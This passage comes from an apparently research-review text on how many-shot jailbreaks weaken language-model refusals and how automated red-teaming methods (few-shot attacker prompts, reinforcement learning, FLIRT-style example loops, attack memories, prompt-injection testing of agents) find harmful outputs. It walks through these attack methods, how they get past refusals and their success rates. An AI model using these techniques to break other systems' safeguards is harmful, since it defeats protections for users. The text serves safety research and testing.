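$$\Delta Z(x) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(x)\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is small when the model gives the $i$-th harmful answer a high probability, and $\eta$ is the step size. This is a first-order approximation, which ignores effects that matter when the change is large.

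The expansion assumes from the start that demonstrations are equivalent to training, although the paper says it proves this. The equation describes what a training step would do, but it doesn't establish that reading the demonstrations does the same thing.

The formula also doesn't explain why longer attacks are stronger. It divides the sum by $N$, so 100 similar demonstrations would move the activation about as far as one, unless $\eta$ grew with the length of the prompt. A more direct test would be to fine-tune a model on the demonstrations and check whether its activations move in the same direction as when the demonstrations are in the prompt. Chen and colleagues don't report such a comparison, but they acknowledge that their approximation leaves out details of the architecture and of how the model chooses its words.

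### Copying by attention heads

Attention heads in a language model carry information from earlier parts of the text to later ones. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Some heads, called induction heads, continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, an induction head raises the probability that "B" comes next. Some induction heads also respond when the earlier pattern is only similar to the current text.

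Induction heads form during the same short period of training in which models gain most of their in-context learning ability. Changes to the architecture that shift the timing of one also shift the other, which suggests a causal link. A prompt full of harmful demonstrations repeats the pattern of a harmful request followed by a compliant answer. Heads that match the final request to the earlier ones could therefore make a compliant opening more likely.

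Anil and colleagues used a simplified model with a single attention head to show how this could produce a power law. The head collects information from $n$ demonstrations and gives each the same weight. It also gives some weight to a token at the start of the prompt. If $v_i$ is the information from demonstration $i$ and $v_0$ is the information from the starting token, the head's output is proportional to

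$$\frac{c}{n+c}\,v_0 + \frac{n}{n+c}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\right)$$

where $c$ depends on how strongly the head attends to the starting token. As $n$ grows, the starting token matters less and the output approaches the average of the demonstrations.

If the demonstrations are identical, the remaining distance from that limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If they differ, each contains the shared task plus some irrelevant detail, which averages out more slowly, so the distance shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the attacker needs four times as many demonstrations to halve it. The negative log-likelihood approaches its limit at the same rate if the limiting probability of success is above zero, so the model gives power laws with exponents of 1 and 1/2.

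Anil and colleagues left testing this mechanism to future work, and their measurements fit it only partly. On dangerous requests, the negative log-likelihood stayed between roughly 400 and 600 as the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 64. With an exponent of 1/2 and a limit of zero, it would have fallen to an eighth of its starting value. For that exponent to hold, most of the total would have to be a part that demonstrations can't remove. This is possible, because demonstrations can't reveal the exact wording of a long answer. But the simplified model doesn't explain why larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had higher exponents, as Anil and colleagues found.

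Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) found more direct evidence of copying. In *Overthinking the Truth*, they gave models classification examples with incorrect labels. In the early layers, the models' provisional predictions were similar whether the labels were right or wrong. After a certain layer, accuracy fell when the labels were wrong. The researchers identified "false induction heads" in the late layers, which attended to the earlier examples and copied their false labels. Removing these heads reduced the loss of accuracy.

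A similar circuit could copy compliance from harmful demonstrations, but producing a wrong label is much simpler than writing a harmful answer, because the model only has to repeat a word from the prompt and has no refusal to overcome. To extend the finding to jailbreaks, researchers would have to remove the suspected attention heads and check whether the model refuses again.

### Does each demonstration add the same evidence?

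Under the Bayesian formula, if every harmful demonstration supplies the same evidence, each one should raise the log-odds of the harmful mode by the same amount. This prediction can be checked against published results. The table converts Zhang and colleagues' text results for GPT-5.4 to log-odds, treating the success rate as the probability of the harmful mode.

| Demonstrations | Success rate | Log-odds | Increase |
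|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8% | −2.11 | – |
| 4 | 29.2% | −0.89 | 1.22 |
| 8 | 35.7% | −0.59 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 46.9% | −0.12 | 0.46 |

The first four demonstrations had about four times the effect of the next four. The variation between runs is far too small to explain that gap, though it could explain the difference between the last two increases. The first increase was the largest in all seven models that Zhang and colleagues tested with text.

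Part of the problem could be that the success rate isn't the same as the probability of the harmful mode. If the harmful mode didn't always succeed, the later gains would be smaller. But this couldn't exactly reproduce GPT-5.4's gains of 18.4, 6.5 and 11.2 percentage points, because gains along a sigmoid rise to a single peak and then fall, but these fall and then rise. Noise in the last two gains would have to explain the remaining difference.

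Zhang and colleagues also suggest that demonstrations on similar topics partly repeat one another, and they subtract a penalty for each overlapping pair. This would explain the large first increase but not the later ones. If the demonstrations are spread evenly over four topics and overlap only within a topic, four demonstrations contain no overlapping pairs, eight contain four pairs, and twelve contain twelve. A penalty large enough to reduce the second increase to 0.30 would make the third about −0.62, so the last four demonstrations should have made GPT-5.4 safer.

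The experiment that varied the share of harmful demonstrations gives another test. With eight demonstrations in total, replacing two harmless ones with two harmful ones should raise the log-odds by the same amount each time. But on GPT-5.4, the log-odds rose by 1.06 when the number of harmful demonstrations went from two to four, by 0.29 from four to six, and by 0.04 from six to eight.

A formula in which each extra demonstration has less effect than the last fits better. Dai and Patel's regression used one, with the log-odds rising in proportion to $\log(k+1)$. When both formulas are fitted to GPT-5.4's results at 0 and 12 demonstrations, this one predicts 29.6% at four and 39.9% at eight, while the equal-evidence formula predicts 19.0% and 31.3%. The actual rates were 29.2% and 35.7%. Two intermediate results can't establish the right formula, but they suggest that early demonstrations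 have more effect than later ones.

This doesn't refute the broader Bayesian idea, in which the evidence from one demonstration can depend on earlier ones. But if that evidence can take any value, the theory fits almost any result, so it predicts very little. Its useful predictions come from the simpler version, which these data don't support.

### Order and filler text

In Dai and Patel's tests with 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations, Gemma and Llama complied much more often when the harmful ones came last. Order should make no difference in the simple Bayesian model, which adds the effects of the demonstrations together. The position of a refusal also made a large difference when Chen and colleagues tested one as a defence.

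A Bayesian model can produce this recency effect if the mode can change during a conversation, since older evidence is then less informative about the current mode. But discounting old evidence can also limit how much evidence accumulates. Suppose each demonstration in the invented example loses 10% of its remaining weight whenever another follows. The total evidence then cannot exceed $0.7/(1-0.9) = 7$ units, so the probability of the harmful mode cannot exceed 52%, however long the prompt is. Claude 2.0's success rates were still rising at 205 demonstrations in most categories, so old demonstrations must lose weight more slowly than this, at least in that model.

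The copying explanation accounts more easily for the effect of demonstration order. The simplified model by Anil and colleagues weights every demonstration equally, but a real attention head can give more weight to nearby text. If it attended only to the last few demonstrations, however, adding more would soon stop strengthening the attack. The training explanation can also account for order if the language model takes a separate step for each demonstration, because later steps can partly undo earlier ones.

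The effect of meaningless filler is harder to explain in any of these three ways. When Kim and colleagues combined lorem ipsum with a role-play instruction, the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 70B rose from 3% to 95%. Lorem ipsum contains no compliant answers to copy and no harmful answers to learn from. It should also be about equally likely in the safe and harmful modes, so it isn't evidence for either.

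The instruction could have pushed the model towards compliance while the filler interfered with whatever normally produces a refusal. Since attention weights add up to one, a long text can draw weight away from other parts of the prompt. But the same filler had little effect on several other models, so this can't be a general rule.

The filler result suggests that, in some models, a long prompt can weaken refusals by a different mechanism from demonstrations. A study that attributes the whole effect of a very long attack to accumulated evidence could therefore overestimate how much the demonstrations contribute. The result doesn't rule out any of the explanations for how ordinary demonstrations work.

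### Can a sigmoid and a power law describe the same data?

Zhang and colleagues describe success with a sigmoid, while Anil and colleagues describe the negative log-likelihood with a power law. These are different quantities, so the curves can have different shapes, but the simplest version of the sigmoid still conflicts with a power law. In that version, once the harmful mode is very likely, each further demonstration multiplies the negative log-likelihood by about $e^{-\alpha}$, provided the harmful mode always gives the chosen answer. A power law falls much more slowly, shrinking by a fixed proportion only each time the number of demonstrations doubles.

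The conflict disappears if the log-odds of success rise with the logarithm of the number of demonstrations. The success rate is then a sigmoid when the number of demonstrations is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and the negative log-likelihood approaches a power law as that number grows. Arora and colleagues tested a curve of this kind, and it fitted about as well as the others in their comparison.

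Averaging over requests could also reconcile the two. Suppose the prior is 0.001 for every request, but the evidence per demonstration varies evenly across requests from 0 to 1.4, averaging 0.7. The table compares the average negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer in this case with its value when the evidence is always 0.7.

| Demonstrations | Evidence always 0.7 | Evidence varies from 0 to 1.4 |
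|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| 32 | Almost 0 | 0.57 |
| 64 | Almost 0 | 0.28 |

Each request follows a sigmoid, but the average in the last column halves with each doubling of the number of demonstrations, which is a power law with an exponent of 1. The requests on which demonstrations have little effect keep the average high. A different spread of evidence would give a different exponent. The published curves also average over many requests, so a power law in those curves doesn't show that any single request follows one.

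Zhang and colleagues tested their sigmoid on results they hadn't used to fit it. The formula predicts the success rate from the number and share of harmful demonstrations, the strength of the alterations and the number of topics. Its predictions were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points, so it is a useful summary of those experiments. But they didn't compare it with other curves, and their prompts contained at most 12 demonstrations. Quite different formulas can give similar predictions over such a short range.

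A better test would track individual requests as the number of demonstrations grows from a few to several hundred. If the log-odds for each request rise linearly and only the average follows a power law, the simple evidence model could still be right. If the individual curves also flatten, each extra demonstration has less effect than the one before.

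## Adding successful test cases to the attacker's prompt

In stochastic few-shot generation, only the red-team model reads the examples, so any gain has to come from the new question that it writes.

### From 500,000 questions to a set of examples

Perez and colleagues used Gopher as both the red-team model and the target. As the target, it worked from a hand-written introduction that set out how a chatbot should behave. It had no training in refusing requests, so the experiment tested whether ordinary conversation would lead it to say something offensive. The procedure had four steps:

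1. The red-team model received the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, with no examples, and continued the list. The researchers cut each text at its first question mark and collected 500,000 different questions.
2. The chatbot replied to each question.
3. A classifier with 1.4 billion parameters estimated the probability $r$ that the reply was offensive. A reply counted as offensive if $r$ was at least 0.5.
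4. The researchers drew five questions from this pool and put them in the list as items 1 to 5. The red-team model wrote item 6, and they drew five more for the next question.

The draw in the last step is random but favours questions that worked. The chance of drawing question $i$ first is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}$$

where the sum covers every question in the pool. The temperature $T$ sets how strongly the draw favours high scores, and the main experiment used 0.1. The researchers didn't put the same question in a prompt twice.

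Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions contains 37 with a score of 0.9 and 963 with a score of 0.1. Each high-scoring question has a weight of $e^{9}$, or about 8,103, and each of the others has a weight of $e^{1}$, or about 2.7. The 37 questions therefore account for 299,800 of the 302,400 total weight, so about 99% of first draws come from them. In about 95% of prompts, all five questions would be successful ones.

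With $T = 1$, the weights would be 2.5 and 1.1, and only 8% of first draws would come from the 37, which is little better than the 3.7% we would get by ignoring the scores.

The random draw also varies the prompts. Even 37 questions can form more than 400,000 different sets of five, so two prompts rarely contain the same five examples.

### What the examples added

The zero-shot questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Adding few-shot examples roughly doubled the rate, to 7.7% according to an appendix.

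Perez and colleagues compared this with two ways of training the red-team model. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 90% of the 18,444 successful zero-shot questions. For reinforcement learning, they started from the fine-tuned model and rewarded it for questions that drew offensive replies. They also penalized it for moving too far from its starting point, trying three penalty strengths. The table also includes questions that paid human testers had written to provoke other chatbots. Its last column, Self-BLEU, measures how similar the questions are to one another.

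| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
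| Human testers | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

Putting five examples in a prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning a 280-billion-parameter model on more than 16,000 examples. The evaluation used 2,598 questions per method, so the one-point gap between the two is about 26 questions, which chance could easily produce. The doubling from zero-shot to few-shot is far too large to be explained by chance.

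More of the few-shot questions were themselves offensive, but these account for only about half of the 4-point gain in offensive replies. According to the appendix, inoffensive questions that drew offensive replies made up 3.1% of all zero-shot tests and 5.2% of all few-shot tests, which accounts for 2.1 points of the gain. The examples therefore also helped the red-team model find harmless-looking questions that the chatbot handled badly.

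A further experiment with a 7-billion-parameter red-team model varied the temperature:

| Setting | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4.3% | 4.8% | 32.5 |
| Few-shot, $T = 1$ | 5.4% | 6.8% | 33.1 |
| Few-shot, $T = 0.1$ | 9.8% | 16.0% | 33.0 |
| Few-shot, $T = 0.01$ | 11.4% | 24.2% | 32.8 |
| Few-shot, $T = 0.001$ | 13.4% | 36.1% | 33.7 |

With $T = 1$, the examples added only about a point, as the worked example suggests. Lowering the temperature kept raising the success rate, because it favours the very highest scores. At $T = 0.001$, a question with a score of 0.99 is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0.98. The share of offensive questions rose even faster, from 4.8% to 36.1%, so a larger part of this gain probably came from rudeness.

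A weakness in all these results is that the same classifier was used to choose the examples and score the new questions, so the method could favour questions whose replies the classifier wrongly marks as offensive. Its labels were right about 84.5% of the time on human-labelled test conversations. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark of that name, warns against evaluating a method with the measure it optimises, and provides a second classifier so that researchers can avoid doing so. The original experiment had no such check, so part of the doubling could be an increase in the classifier's mistakes.

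### Success and variety

Questions generated by reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot gave bad answers when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so the model learned to keep asking that. A developer who ran 10,000 of these questions would collect about 4,200 failures but learn mainly about one weakness.

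Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of questions the red-team model generates because it rewards a familiar kind of question as much as a new one. Stochastic few-shot generation keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the examples in the prompt each time, so it is less likely to settle on one pattern.

Self-BLEU puts a number on the repetition. BLEU, a score from research on machine translation, measures how many of the short word sequences in one text also appear in another. For a set of questions $x_1, \dots, x_N$, Self-BLEU takes each question's closest match and averages the scores:

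$$\text{Self-BLEU} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j \neq i}\ \text{BLEU}(x_i, x_j)$$

The score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means more repetition. To save computation, Perez and colleagues compared each question with a random sample of 1,000 others. Few-shot examples raised the score by only 2 points, while reinforcement learning with the weakest penalty doubled it. The methods ranked in the same order on three other measures. For example, the share of three-word sequences that were unique fell from 70.5% to 66.8% with few-shot examples and to 23.3% with the weakest penalty.

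All these measures compare wording. "If you were invisible, what would you do?" and "If you were invisible, where would you go?" share several word sequences and count as similar. "How would you spend a day when nobody could see you?" shares almost none with either, although it tests the same weakness. A set of test cases can therefore have a low Self-BLEU score and still cover only a narrow set of ideas.

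Later researchers have adjusted the measure. *MTSA* (2025) averages it with one based on sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) calculates Self-BLEU only on successful test cases, using random subsets of 100. This matters to a developer because a method could generate questions about hundreds of subjects but succeed on only one. The scores in the table above cover all of a method's questions, so they don't show whether this happened with few-shot generation.

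### The trade-off in later systems

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the same trade-off with newer models. Qwen2.5-14B was trained with reinforcement learning to attack Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model that was also trained against the successful attacks. In three runs, the first-attempt success rate against the original Phi-4-mini rose from 0–4% to 58–85%, while the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request fell by 37–39%.

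Some of that fall reflects length, since the attacks grew longer during training and long texts tend to have closer embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, the fall was between 28% and 32%. The tactics also changed. None of the untrained model's 20 successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical case, but 63% of successful attacks did so near the end of training.

In two of the runs, however, variety at first increased by as much as 66% as success rose, before it fell. The runs used the same 26 test requests, and Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so the final figures may somewhat exaggerate the loss of variety.

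In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the trained red-team model succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal it had trained on, compared with 34% for zero-shot attacks by Qwen3-8B. On unfamiliar kinds of goal, the rates were 29% and 21%. The successful zero-shot attacks were slightly more varied than the trained model's. Adding a reward for variety sometimes improved both the success rate on unfamiliar goals and the variety of attacks, but it made training less stable, and some runs produced very poor attackers.

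In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to avoid the trade-off by dividing the work between the two methods. A language model with a few examples in its prompt proposes many different attack goals, but doesn't have to make the attacks succeed. Reinforcement learning then trains a red-team model to achieve those goals. The attacks were varied by the usual measures, but the researchers noticed that the model relied on a small set of tactics, so they added a reward for using a different style from earlier attempts.

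### Models that refuse

The Gopher chatbot gave offensive replies to ordinary questions, so a large zero-shot round was bound to elicit some. A model with safety training is a harder target. Mazeika and colleagues tested zero-shot and stochastic few-shot generation on 21 open models. They also changed the task by requiring the red-team model to produce a prompt that would elicit a specific harmful behaviour, such as writing a particular kind of malware.

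These are the attack success rates on HarmBench's 200 standard requests for eight of the models. "Direct" means sending the request as written.

| Target | Direct | Zero-shot | Stochastic few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 8.7% | 35.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 21.5% | 27.8% | 51.5% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 14.0% | 26.0% | 25.0% |
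| Zephyr 7B | 83.0% | 79.3% | 77.0% |
| R2D2 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 47.0% |

Across all 21 models, the few-shot average was 44.3% and the zero-shot average was 31.1%. (The paper prints a lower zero-shot average, 25.4%, because it includes eight closed models on which the researchers didn't run the few-shot method.)

The gain is very small on Llama 2, the most resistant family. Its attack success rates rose at least sixfold, but only to 2.5% or 3%, which is five or six requests out of 200. The rates rose for all three model sizes, so there is probably a small effect, but a few mistakes by the judge could account for much of the increase.

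R2D2 shows that a model can resist zero-shot attacks and still be vulnerable to few-shot ones. Mazeika and colleagues made it by training a model to refuse while it was under attack from GCG, which searches for an effective string of characters. GCG then succeeded on none of the 200 requests, and R2D2 also refused nearly every direct and zero-shot request. But R2D2 had learned to resist strange strings of characters, while few-shot generation produced attacks in ordinary sentences, which succeeded 47% of the time.

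Two changes to the few-shot method make it look stronger in this experiment than the original version would. The researchers chose examples by how likely the target was to begin its reply with a particular cooperative phrase, rather than by a judge's score. They also repeated the process several times, an approach that later methods developed further. Neither change applied to the zero-shot method, which did not use the target's responses.

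The two methods probably didn't use the same number of attempts per result, either. Every few-shot rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, as expected if each of the 200 requests had one final prompt. The zero-shot rates aren't, so they seem to average several prompts per request. If so, the table compares few-shot prompts selected by a search with typical zero-shot attempts, and some of the 45-point gain on R2D2 might come from the search rather than from the examples. A fairer test would generate as many zero-shot prompts as few-shot ones and choose the best by the same probability.

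There are no few-shot results for closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, perhaps because the method needs the target's probabilities. Zero-shot generation did only slightly better than direct requests on these two models. It succeeded 11.1% of the time on one version of GPT-4, compared with 10.0% for direct requests, and 0.5% on Claude 2, compared with 0%.

### A test with small changes

*Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models* (Nöther, Singla and Radanović, 2025) tested both methods on a narrower task. The red-team model had to make small changes to an existing prompt so that the target would give a toxic reply. The few-shot version added three successful rewrites from the zero-shot round to the red-team model's prompt. The standard Llama 2 chat model refused to work with harmful prompts, so the researchers used a version trained without refusals as the red-team model.

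The table shows attack success rates for two sets of starting prompts. One came from people who had tried to provoke an AI assistant, and the other contained ordinary instructions.

| Target | Provocative: zero-shot | Provocative: few-shot | Ordinary: zero-shot | Ordinary: few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (Alpaca) | 1.83% | 1.71% | 0.01% | 1.56% |
| Vicuna 7B | 1.71% | 1.98% | 0.03% | 0.64% |
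| Llama 2 7B | 0.83% | 0.68% | 0.02% | 0.34% |

Nöther and colleagues conclude that successful examples help, but for provocative prompts the success rate fell on two of the three targets. The clear gains are on ordinary prompts, where the red-team model often seems to have abandoned the original subject. When the researchers read successful few-shot cases from Llama 2, only 21% of the replies were still related to the starting prompt. The three examples probably supplied harmful subject matter that the ordinary prompts lacked.

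This isn't a close replication, because the examples were fixed rather than drawn at random for each prompt, and the limit on changes left the red-team model little freedom to use them. The result still suggests that examples help less when the attacker can't choose the subject, as it could in the original experiment.

*Active Attacks* (2025) judged red-team methods by how useful their prompts were for safety training. Its in-context learning baseline found few effective prompts, and models trained on those prompts blocked only about half of the attacks from all the methods combined. Models trained on prompts from the paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning, blocked nearly all of these attacks.

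### When the pool contains no successes

Stochastic few-shot generation needs a first success. If the target refuses all 1,000 questions in a pool, every score is close to zero and every weight is close to $e^0$, which is 1, so the draw is almost uniform. The red-team model then receives five random failures, which give it no information about what would work better.

Because $r$ is a probability, a partial success can still help. A question whose reply scores 0.3 is about 18 times as likely to be drawn as one whose reply scores 0.01. But a well-trained model tends to answer harmful requests with similar short refusals, so the judge has little basis for scoring one above another.

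If only one question in the pool succeeds, the red-team model might produce many variations on it. For example, if one question in a pool of 1,000 scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the high-scoring question will appear in about 99.9% of prompts, next to four failures.

A larger first round can help if successes are rare. At a zero-shot success rate of 0.001%, 500,000 questions would produce about five successes, enough to fill one prompt. This is practical when the tester is looking for any kind of failure, but less so when they want one particular behaviour and need a separate pool for it.

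Reinforcement learning can also stall without successes. In the training that Tava used, the red-team model writes 16 attacks on each request, and the reward $r_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each attack's influence on the weights depends on

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \eta}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards, and $\eta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If all 16 attacks fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from whether they succeeded. Early in training, only 39% of the groups contained both successes and failures. By the end, 89% did.

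The probabilities that Mazeika and colleagues used offer one way around the problem. If the target refuses two prompts, but one makes a cooperative opening a hundred times as likely as the other, the search can build on that prompt. Like negative log-likelihood, this method requires access to the target's probabilities.

People can also supply the first examples. To study how the chatbot discussed different groups, Perez and colleagues turned 20 offensive questions by human testers into templates with a blank for the group's name. They prompted the red-team model with five templates at a time, chosen with equal probability, and it generated 100,000 new ones. The most effective new templates led to offensive replies more than half the time. Human examples can start the process without any earlier success on the target, but they also steer it towards weaknesses that people have already thought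 of.

A developer can still learn from a pool that contains no successful attacks. If the model answers 500,000 independent questions without a failure, and the judge misses nothing, its true failure rate on similar questions is probably below 1 in 170,000. The rate can be much higher on other kinds of prompts. R2D2 failed on fewer than 2% of zero-shot prompts, but the few-shot search found a successful attack for nearly half of the requests.

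## Loops and memories that reuse successful attacks

Stochastic few-shot generation draws its examples only after the judge has scored a whole pool of questions, whereas a feedback loop can add each new success to the example set in time to influence the next attempt.

An attacker therefore doesn't need hundreds of thousands of zero-shot questions to find a few that work, because a weak success can lead to a better one a few attempts later. But the attempts are no longer independent, because an early success affects every attempt after it. A loop can use all its remaining attempts on variations of one lucky success.

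### FLIRT

Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues at Amazon compared several such loops in *FLIRT* (2023). Most of their targets were image generators, namely Stable Diffusion v1-4 (2022) and four versions of it with increasingly strong safety settings. The success rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the study clearly shows how the choice of examples affects a loop.

The red-team model was GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. Its prompt contained an instruction and four example prompts, which the researchers had written by hand as seeds. Each iteration had four steps:

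1. The red-team model wrote a new image prompt.
2. The target generated an image from it.
3. Two classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, each estimated the probability that the image was unsafe. The attempt succeeded if either estimate passed 0.5.
4. After a success, an update rule decided whether the new prompt should replace one of the four examples.

The researchers ran 1,000 iterations with each of three sets of seeds.

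### Four update rules

The simplest rule treats the examples as a queue. Each successful prompt replaces the oldest example, so four successes remove all the human-written seeds.

A stack keeps most of the seeds. Each success replaces only the most recent addition, and the other three examples never change.

Under the scoring rule, the loop keeps whichever set of examples scores best. If $X^t$ is the list of examples at iteration $t$, the next list is

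$$X^{t+1} = \arg\max_{X \in \mathcal{X}_t} \sum_{i} \lambda_i O_i(X)$$

where $\mathcal{X}_t$ contains the current list and every list that results from swapping one example for the new prompt. With four examples, there are five lists to compare. Each $O_i$ is an objective and $\lambda_i$ is its weight.

In the main experiment, the only objective was effectiveness, the sum of both classifiers' scores over all the examples. With this objective alone, a new prompt replaced the weakest example if the new prompt scored higher. The researchers also tried adding an objective for diversity, which sums the dissimilarity of every pair of examples, and one for low toxicity, which favours prompts that a text filter would rate as harmless.

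The fourth rule combines scoring with the stack. A new success replaces the most recent addition only if it improves the score. If nothing has changed for several iterations, the loop makes the replacement anyway.

Scoring can lead to repetition. Suppose the four examples score 1.8, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9 out of a possible 2, and the red-team model writes an exact copy of the best one. If the copy also scores 1.8, it replaces the weakest example and raises the total from 5.4 to 6.3. The prompt now contains the same example twice, which makes another copy more likely.

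The diversity objective works against this. If any two different prompts have a dissimilarity of 0.6, the six pairs in the original list add up to 3.6. The copy lowers the sum to 3.0 because two identical prompts have a dissimilarity of zero. The swap gains 0.9 for effectiveness and loses 0.6 times the diversity weight, so the rule rejects the copy if that weight is above 1.5.

### Success rates and duplicates

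The table gives the success rate for each rule, then the share of prompts that were unique. The last column is for the researchers' own version of stochastic few-shot generation, and the last row is for a text model.

| Target | Queue | Stack | Scoring | Scoring and stack | Stochastic few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 54.2% / 40.3% | 63.1% / 94.2% | 85.2% / 57.1% | 69.7% / 97.3% | 33.6% / 97.8% |
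| Weak safety | 61.6% / 46.9% | 61.3% / 96.6% | 79.4% / 71.6% | 68.2% / 97.1% | 34.4% / 97.3% |
| Medium safety | 54.7% / 66.8% | 49.8% / 96.8% | 90.8% / 30.8% | 56.3% / 95.1% | 23.9% / 98.7% |
| Strong safety | 67.3% / 33.3% | 38.8% / 96.3% | 84.6% / 38.1% | 41.8% / 91.9% | 18.6% / 99.1% |
| Maximum safety | 46.7% / 47.3% | 33.3% / 97.2% | 41.0% / 88.8% | 34.6% / 96.8% | 14.1% / 98.0% |
| GPT-Neo (text) | 38.8% / 93.8% | 46.2% / 94.4% | 50.9% / 84.8% | 52.4% / 95.3% | 9.9% / 100% |

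Scoring had the highest success rate on four of the five image models, but it didn't necessarily find the most weaknesses. On the original Stable Diffusion, it produced only 571 different prompts per 1,000. The combined rule produced 973, and only 303 of its attempts failed, so at least 670 different prompts succeeded. A developer who wanted varied successful attacks would have done better with the combined rule, despite its lower success rate.

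By the same arithmetic, scoring still beat stochastic few-shot generation on this model. At least 423 of its different prompts succeeded, compared with at most 336 for the older method.

However, that comparison favours the loops in two ways. They started with four hand-written examples, while the older method had only the instruction. The older method also drew its examples from a pool of 1,000 prompts, whereas Perez and colleagues had used 500,000. A pool that small may contain few strong successes.

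In another experiment, the scoring rule's success rate on Stable Diffusion was a little over 40% when none of the four seeds produced an unsafe image by itself, and over 90% when two did. The loop can therefore start without a working example, but much of its advantage seems to come from the seeds people wrote.

On the original Stable Diffusion, the low-toxicity objective reduced the share of toxic prompts from 82.7% to 6.7%, while the success rate fell from 93.2% to 53.6%. A filter that reads only the prompt would have missed most of these attacks. On the version with weak safety settings, the success rate rose from 84.7% to 98.2%, and none of the prompts were toxic. These runs used a single set of seeds, which may be why the results varied so much.

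### The rules on text models

In the text experiment, GPT-Neo was both the red-team model and the target, and a classifier called ToxiGen judged the replies. The loops drew toxic replies four to five times as often as stochastic few-shot generation, but GPT-Neo had no refusal training, so this doesn't show that the loops would work on a model that refuses.

The scoring rule for text is also odd. For images, the formula uses the classifier's score for the target's output, but for text, Mehrabi and colleagues define the score as the toxicity of the prompt itself. If their program worked that way, it selected rude questions rather than questions that drew rude replies.

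In *Be a Multitude to Itself*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the four rules on seven text models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and got a different ranking. On average, the queue rule succeeded 47% of the time, the scoring rule 45%, and the stack and combined rules 32% each.

The results for variety changed too. Li and colleagues used Self-BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, and found that the stack's prompts were the most repetitive and those from scoring were the least. In the original study, the stack had produced almost no duplicates. Both results could be right. A stack keeps showing the model the same three examples, so the new prompts may follow one pattern and differ by only a few words, which a count of exact duplicates would miss.

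The best rule depends on the models and on whether the tester wants many successful attacks or many different ones.

### What later tools store

Later tools kept the loop but stored more than four prompts. Li and colleagues built a pool of both good and bad examples. *RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gave a memory to an automated attacker that tests code agents, systems that use a language model to write and run programs.

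In *AGENTICRED*, Yuan, Nöther and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 design entire red-teaming programs, with each generation building on an archive of earlier designs. In *ASPIRE*, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested agents for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material such as an email or web page take control of an agent that reads it.

| Tool | What it stores | How it reuses the memory | Success rate with and without it |
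|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Every prompt, with a score from 0 to 10 | Shows the red-team model one good and one bad example | 80% with a bad example, 68% with a second good one instead |
| Guo and colleagues | Full records of successful attacks | Retrieves the three most similar records, favouring short ones | 70.3% and 61.2% on one agent, 77.8% and 68.0% on another |
| Yuan and colleagues | Failed and successful prompts | Avoids known failures and can reward distance from known successes | No separate test |
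| He and colleagues | Lessons about how to search | Retrieves lessons that fit the current stage of the search | 52.4% and 45.0% on one benchmark, 37.8% and 32.2% on another |

### Prompt pools and experience replay

Li and colleagues started with a pool of 12 prompts. They gave GPT-3.5, the red-team model, one high-scoring and one low-scoring prompt each time it wrote a new one, and added the result to the pool whether or not it worked. They hoped the low-scoring examples would keep new prompts from all being based on the same few successes.

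Replacing the bad example with a second good one is the fairest test of this idea, because the number of examples stays the same. Doing so lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points, or about 29 of the 240 prompts, and made the prompts slightly more alike. Removing the bad example without replacing it lowered the success rate further, to 63%, but made the prompts slightly more varied.

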